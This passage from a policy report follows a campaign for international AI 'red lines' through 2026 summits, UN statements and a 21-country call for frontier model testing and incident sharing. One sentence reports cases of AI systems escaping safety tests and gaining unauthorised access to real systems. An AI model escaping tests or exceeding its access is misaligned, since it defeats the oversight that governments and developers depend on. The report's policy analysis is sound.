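TFS sees incident reporting and red lines as two parts of one system. Red lines set the limits, and incident reports show when an AI system is getting close to one or when a new kind of harm requires a new limit. The two are slightly in tension, because Segerie had told reporters that the goal was to prevent large and possibly irreversible harms rather than react to them. Reports of near misses reduce this tension, since governments can learn from them before anything irreversible happens. Incident reporting would do very little to prevent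 a sudden catastrophe with no warning signs.

### The 2026 deadline

Under the campaign's timetable, states could endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance could then list clear, verifiable red lines in an outcome document in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could start talks on a binding treaty.

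The first step probably failed. TFS took part in the India summit and its side events, and the London Roundtable had been an official pre-summit event. But the campaign's account of its progress mentions only a workshop in Delhi, not any endorsement by states. The July dialogue doesn't seem to have settled the matter either. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported.

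The closest thing to success came on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

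That body looks a lot like the one the campaign wants, and the signatories are a coalition of willing states. However, asking countries to consider a body is a much smaller step than opening treaty talks, and the three requirements Stanciuc describes do not include a list of prohibitions. The statement also cites recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. This fits TFS's view that incidents push governments to act, and suggests that the incidents may have mattered more than any campaign.

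There is little sign that the campaign's workshops had much direct influence. Representatives of Canada, Singapore and the EU attended, and all three back the statement. But representatives of the UK, India and Japan also attended, and their governments did not sign it. The United States, China and France did not sign either. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

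On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also asked them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His timetable runs to late 2027. The last event on the calendar that the London participants drew up is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. With the United States hosting that summit, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.
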